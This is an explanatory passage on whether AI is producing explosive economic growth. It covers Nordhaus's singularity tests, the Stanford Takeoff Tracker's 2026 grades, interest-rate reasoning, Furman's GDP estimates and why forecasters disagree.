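As in Quiggin's argument about cheap computing, the model's result depends on an elasticity. Here it is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information can replace the other things that firms use and people buy. Information comes to dominate the economy only if this elasticity is above one.

For consumers, Nordhaus gives a simple rule:

yearly growth in spending on information, relative to everything else = (σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

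Here σ is the elasticity, and h₁ and h₂ are the rates at which productivity improves in the information industry and in the rest of the economy. If σ is 1.25 and productivity improves 10 percentage points a year faster in the information industry, relative spending on information rises by 2.5% a year. Computers' share of consumer spending would then have risen from 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later, which is almost exactly what happened. At that pace, it would take well over a century for computers to make up half of spending.

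For firms, the model combines information capital K, whose quality A improves at a constant rate h, with a slow-growing input L that stands for labour and everything else. With an elasticity above one, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, output becomes proportional to A·K, and

growth rate of output = h + s·(output ÷ K)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. Suppose h is 10%, the economy invests a fifth of its output, and each dollar of capital produces 40 cents a year. Output then grows by 18%. Ten years later each dollar of better capital produces $1.04, and growth is 31%. After another ten years it is 64%. Growth therefore accelerates even though the machines improve at a steady pace. Output is still finite on every date, which makes this a "Type I" explosion in the terms of Aghion and colleagues.

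An economy that still depends on workers takes a long time to reach this stage. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. In year 80, wages rise by 200% a year, although workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

### The tests and their results

Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity from the model of production and looked for them in American data:

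| Expected sign | What the figures showed in 2015 | Sign present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | No |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–12 | No |
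| The capital stock grows much faster than output | Grew more slowly than output in all three periods | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, but computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% | Yes |
| Wages rise ever faster | Rose by 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–13 | No |

A seventh test, of consumer spending, found that from 1929 to 2012 goods that became relatively expensive tended to take a larger share of spending, which suggests an elasticity below one. The pattern reversed after 1990, but too weakly to be statistically reliable.

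Five of the seven tests were therefore negative. For the two positive ones, Nordhaus extended the trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. If the share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but called this tentative because it rested on trends to date. Extending the trend in a straight line may also overstate the wait, since capital's share in the model climbs faster once growth picks up.

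Nordhaus also looked at warfare, where the incentive to replace people with machines is unusually strong. Even there, pay had risen slightly as a share of US defence spending over the previous two decades.

Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that four of the six predictions about production had the wrong sign. His title suggests that the model failed, which is a different conclusion from Nordhaus's. If the model poorly describes how a singularity would begin, its failed predictions are weak evidence about when one might come. The model assumes that information capital improves steadily for decades, so a singularity in the model comes with decades of warning. An AI system that could suddenly do most human work would not have to follow that path. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant objected that Nordhaus had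 used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very particular view of technical change.

### The Takeoff Tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a set of regularly updated indicators of AI's economic effects. Its Takeoff Tracker, which the Lab explains in *Tracking the economic singularity*, follows 12 US data series that should eventually change if AI causes explosive growth.

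The Lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. Its list of the original six comes from the 2021 version of the paper and differs slightly from the 2015 list. The Lab dropped three tests from it:

- **How easily capital replaces labour.** This is the most important number in the model, but economists can't produce timely and consistent estimates of it.
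- **Capital compared with output.** The ratio could move either way. Firms might install a lot of equipment before it raises output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each machine would produce far more, which would push it down.
- **Productivity growth that official accounts miss.** By definition, no standard series records it. The Lab hopes to add a measure later.

The new indicators include interest rates, energy use and a measure of how close an industry is to running without people. To calculate the last of these, the Lab works out how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital, counting every supplier. If the share for electronics reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human work at any stage.

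To grade an indicator, the Lab first fits a straight trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far and for how long it tends to stray from that trend. The Lab then simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming that the trend went flat in 2010 and allowing for error in the fitted trend. It then compares the indicator's average over the latest year with the simulated values. A result in the top 5% counts as strong evidence of takeoff, one in the next 15% as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

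These were the grades in mid-2026:

| Indicator | Grade | The Lab's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in total factor productivity | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Growth in labour productivity | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | High, but not decisively unusual |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
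| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest industry | Neutral | Flat, and below an earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level in the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
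| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its average |

The Lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. Phil Trammell, one of its researchers, writes that there is "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in the figures for the whole economy.

Five of the 12 indicators received positive grades. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, five or more would do so about 7% of the time. Several indicators overlap, however, which makes such clusters more common. The choice of 2010 also matters, because the Lab chose it so that a trend which simply continues counts as evidence. Both strong grades are for trends that began long before ChatGPT. They show that capital's share and the weight of software and research are well above their 2010 levels, but not that AI has made either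 rise faster.

Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Nordhaus warned that the official figure includes housing rents, wear and tear on equipment, and some of self-employed people's earnings from their own work. Economists have attributed the rise to firms' greater power over prices and to weaker trade unions. A rising capital share together with faster productivity growth would be a better sign of takeoff, but so far only the capital share has risen.

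### What interest rates imply

Production statistics describe the recent past, whereas long-term interest rates depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors who expected AI to transform the world would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract lenders.

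A standard formula in economics expresses this as

real interest rate = ρ + x + γ·g

where ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of income per person, and γ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time. If γ is 1, each extra point of expected growth raises the rate by one point.

Chow and colleagues pointed out in their original post that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely for decades or financial markets badly underestimate how soon it will come.

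The strength of the argument depends on how confident investors would have to be before rates moved noticeably. The rough estimates in the table assume that income per person grows by 2% a year for eight years and may then jump to 30% a year. They set γ at 1, ignore extinction, and average the value of a future dollar over both outcomes.

| Chance investors give to the jump | Added to the ten-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
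|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 100% | 4.9 points | 17.8 points |

If investors were certain of explosive growth in the 2030s, interest rates would be far outside their normal range. A 10% chance would add less than half a percentage point, too little to separate from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. The Tracker's neutral grade therefore suggests that investors don't firmly expect explosive growth within the decade, but they could easily think it has a 10% chance.

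Sources disagree on whether faster growth from AI would raise or lower real interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI mainly brought more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would matter less in the future. If it brought new goods that people badly wanted, such as many more years of healthy life, they might save more to afford them. Nordhaus wrote in 2015 that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, whereas the Stanford Lab expects them to rise because each unit of capital would produce more.

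*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that accept a lower return on productive capital because being wealthy when AI arrives has a strategic value. In the model, this creates a gap between interest rates and the return on capital, and could put strong upward pressure on interest rates well before any breakthrough. A rise would still be hard to interpret, because an investment boom also raises rates by increasing the demand for funds, whether or not the investments pay off.

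### What AI has added to output so far

American companies are in the middle of an investment boom, spending about $840 billion a year, or roughly 2.5% of US GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He estimates that the extra construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The accompanying stock market boom also made shareholders richer and encouraged them to spend, bringing the estimated total increase to about 0.6%.

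Data centre spending has had a small effect on GDP because most of the equipment comes from abroad. By late 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1% of GDP went on imports, which add to other countries' output. Higher interest rates also held back other investment, such as housing.

A year earlier, Furman had made the much more dramatic calculation that American growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The calculation removes this investment from GDP but not the imports that came with it. Unlike the 2026 simulation, it also doesn't account for what people and firms would have done with the money instead.

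Neither figure measures what AI can do. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. An economic singularity would need AI to raise what the economy can produce, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". In an interview for Feng Difan's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. Furman's preferred forecast is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

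Other economists also find little effect so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the recent pickup in American productivity to causes that were at work before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington think tank CSIS doubts that there has been any real pickup. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity grew by just 0.07% after the San Francisco Fed adjusted for firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. This measure is too erratic for one year to prove much, but the figure doesn't support the idea of a boom.

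### How much calm figures can show

US output growth in any year typically differs from its average by about two percentage points. If the long-run rate rose from 2% to 3%, economists would need about 16 years of data to be reasonably sure of the change. The spread of broadband raised US growth by about one point in the late 1990s, according to Diane Coyle's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), so even an important technology's effect can be hard to detect in output figures. Growth of 10% would stand out within a year or two. Output figures would therefore confirm a growth explosion quickly but provide little early warning.

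Measured productivity might even fall at first. Furman divides companies into three groups. Most have hardly begun to use AI. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but have not yet benefited, which lowers their measured productivity. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it and are gaining a lot. If the other companies follow, productivity will dip and then climb, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Furman thinks large gains would still follow even if AI models stopped improving today.

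Nordhaus expected the replacement of human labour to "flash sufficient warning signals" for society to prepare. Such warning is likely if automation spreads task by task, as it has in the past, because capital's share and the weight of information capital would rise for decades beforehand. If one general system learned to do most jobs within a few years, economic figures would change only once firms had installed it. Results from tests of AI's abilities, and records of how much research it does inside AI companies, would change earlier. This early evidence is less reliable, however, because an impressive test result doesn't guarantee any effect on output.

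World economic growth has not noticeably risen, so forecasts that AI would visibly raise it by 2026 were wrong. The figures also limit how much AI could have changed the economy so far, apart from gains that GDP can't measure. They are much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

### Why forecasters remain far apart

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compiled 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth, published between March 2023 and September 2025. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

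The lowest estimate, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, is that AI will raise US productivity by 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with 20% of the tasks in the US economy, then assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumes an average saving on these tasks of 27% on labour, or about 15% on total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives the 0.7% rise.

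These assumptions rule out explosive growth before any evidence about AI is considered. Even if AI took over every task in the economy, a 15% saving on each would raise productivity by only about 15%, or 1.4 points a year for ten years. Faster growth would require AI to cut costs much further, create new products or speed up research. Several of the other low forecasts use the same method, and the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe, 0.2 points a year, also uses the same 23% and 27% figures. The agreement among these economists is therefore weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

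The high forecasts have a similar problem, because they describe what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year by assuming full automation within 20 years. The 30% figure comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* model, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next decade. Both figures also include the usual growth, so Cunningham's table slightly exaggerates the gap.

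*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above the official baseline of about 2%. Respondents differed more about the extreme case. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, economists agreed that exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 could raise growth a great deal, but gave it a 14% chance of happening.

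Moll and Imas, whose baseline is 4–5%, suspect that people at AI companies see rapid change around them and extrapolate it to the rest of the economy. This is plausible because programming has changed much faster than most work. The same argument can apply to economists, whose data and careers come almost entirely from a period of steady growth.

*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. The article suggests that the cause may be the beliefs they start with, more than anything they believe about AI. If one person begins with a 1% chance of explosive growth and another with 50%, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not, the first should move to about 3% and the second to 75%. The gap between them grows from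 49 points to 72, although they have reasoned equally well from the same evidence.

Current economic figures can do little to close that gap, because someone who expects an explosion in the late 2030s and someone who expects no explosion at all would both have predicted roughly the growth seen in 2026.
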